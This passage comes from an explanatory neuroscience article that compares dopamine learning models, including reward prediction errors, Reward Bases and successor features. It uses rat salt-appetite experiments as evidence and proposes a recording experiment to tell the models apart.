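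The dopamine signal shrank as the mice learned, and it was smaller when a mouse repeated its last response to the same sound. The signal grew when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise. Rewards that were larger or smaller than expected did not reliably change it. In the ventral striatum, by contrast, dopamine followed reward prediction errors.

Greenstreet and colleagues also paired stimulation of dopamine release in the tail of the striatum with a sound and a choice, and the mice became more likely to repeat that choice. Pairing the stimulation with the outcome had no reliable effect, and neither did stimulating the ventral striatum. The results show that different dopamine signals can drive different kinds of learning, but the signal in the tail of the striatum doesn't help an animal change its priorities. A delivery robot that learned only from action errors would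 keep taking the ring road because it had always done so, however expensive electricity became.

### Animals that change their preferences at once

The clearest evidence that animals can assign a new value to a known outcome comes from an experiment with salt. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, taught rats that when a metal lever appeared, water about three times as salty as the sea would flow into their mouths. A second lever predicted sugar water, and a third predicted nothing. The rats learned to turn away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

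After at least 50 such pairings, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that produce the bodily signs of salt deficiency, which these rats had never experienced. The next day they presented the levers without any liquid. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, and sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it over 1,000 percent more than on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever didn't change, and they still ignored the third lever.

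The rats had only ever found the salt water disgusting, so a learner that stores one value per cue would have kept avoiding the lever until it tasted the salt again. Reward Bases can explain the change because the rat's need for salt goes from negative to positive, and the lever's value changes with it. When the rats' salt levels returned to normal several days later, the lever lost some of its attraction, again before the rats had retasted the strong solution.

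The experiment is a limited test of successor features for two reasons. A planner would behave in the same way, since the lever led to salt in a single step. The salt water also flowed into the rats' mouths whatever they did, so they had every chance to learn to predict it accurately. Animals that have successfully avoided something may have no such prediction to re-score, as with the rat that never visited the stream.

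Salt may also be a special case, since *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* describes it as the only food known to act as either a punishment or a reward depending on the state of the body. In that study, the taste of salt under normal conditions lowered the activity of rats' dopamine cells below its resting level. After the researchers depleted the rats of sodium, the same taste caused peaks in activity larger than those for sugar.

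*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* shows that a fairly standard learner can reproduce these responses to taste. The learner's reward depends on how far the body is from its ideal state, so salt becomes rewarding when the animal needs it. A single prediction error is enough because the reward itself has changed. The model doesn't explain why a rat approaches the lever before it tastes the salt.

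Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that indicates recent activity, in separate rats rather than recording dopamine cells. When the salt lever and salt deficiency occurred together, Fos rose by more than 450 percent in the midbrain area that contains many dopamine cells. This suggests that the area was involved but doesn't show what error its cells signaled. More direct evidence comes from a study described by Dudhabhate and Costa, in which reducing the value of one reward immediately reduced the dopamine response to it.

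### What a single error can still explain

Much of this evidence is compatible with one shared error if another part of the brain supplies better predictions. A planning system in the cortex could work out that the lever leads to salt and that salt is now valuable, and dopamine cells could then respond to the updated total. The orbitofrontal result from Costa and colleagues gives this idea some support. The classic account can also explain other results if the learner has a richer description of the situation. For example, dopamine responses to a cue fall when researchers add unannounced rewards, and a TD learner shows the same fall if it keeps track of the time between trials.

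Research on how the brain computes the reward prediction error also supports the classic account. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* describes mice that learned to associate a smell with direct stimulation of dopamine fibres, in place of a natural reward. The mice's dopamine cells began to respond to the smell, and their activity dipped when the stimulation didn't come. These are the classic signs of a reward prediction error, although both effects were only about 5 percent as large as the response to unexpected water. Training also strengthened the response to the smell in D1 cells, a class of striatal cells. Stimulating D1 cells produces the TD pattern in dopamine cells, even in untrained mice.

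Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, reports reactions to this work. Nathaniel Daw, who helped develop the feature-specific model, called it "a really beautiful study". He noted that it remains unclear how the brain determines a reward's value and where the error signals go. Kauê Costa, who led the study of neutral sounds, wanted evidence that the stimulation changes an animal's choices. Vijay Namboodiri said the results don't completely rule out his alternative theory of dopamine.

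The circuit is consistent with dopamine carrying one error or several. A brain with separate predictions for food and water would need to make the same calculation for each, and several copies of the circuit could do this in parallel. The researchers stimulated many D1 cells together, so their experiment couldn't show whether smaller groups of cells have separate loops.

Dudhabhate and Costa think that models with several parallel values can account for identity errors and for the immediate effect of devaluation, but they conclude that a theory based only on value can't explain learning without any reward. The experiments with neutral cues are the strongest evidence for this view. They show that dopamine carries more than reward errors, but they don't show that animals use the additional errors to re-score their options when their needs change.

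### An experiment that would separate the models

Researchers could combine the salt experiment with recordings of many single cells. A rat would learn that one tone predicts salt water and another predicts food, while the researchers follow the same dopamine cells throughout. They would then make the rat salt-deficient for the first time and play the salt tone without delivering any salt. The models predict different responses:

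| Account | Response to the salt tone before the rat retastes salt |
|---|---|
| Classic error with one stored value | All cells still dip |
| Classic error with values from a planner | All cells change to a burst |
| Reward Bases, with errors scaled by need | The cells that carry most of the salt error change to a burst |
| Sensory errors | Cells that track the taste of salt respond as they did before |
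| Feature-specific errors | Cells respond as they did before |

The sensory-error model could still explain a change in behaviour if the rat's need directly changed the value of the salt taste. A planner and Reward Bases would both change behaviour immediately, so researchers would have to use the recordings to distinguish them. Researchers could also inactivate the orbitofrontal cortex during the test. If the rat still approached the source of salt, it would be less likely that it was planning.

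A change to the maze would test whether animals can do more than re-evaluate their current behavior. Researchers could put the salt water at the end of a side alley, let the rat discover it, and then give the rat time to learn a route that avoids it. A rat that stores successor features only for its usual route would expect almost no salt from the junction onward, so it would walk past the alley when it first became salt-deficient. A rat that plans would turn into the alley. So would a rat that uses generalized policy improvement, if it had kept its predictions for an earlier policy that visited the alley. Researchers could tell these two apart by comparing rats that had once followed such a route with rats that had only been placed beside the salt.
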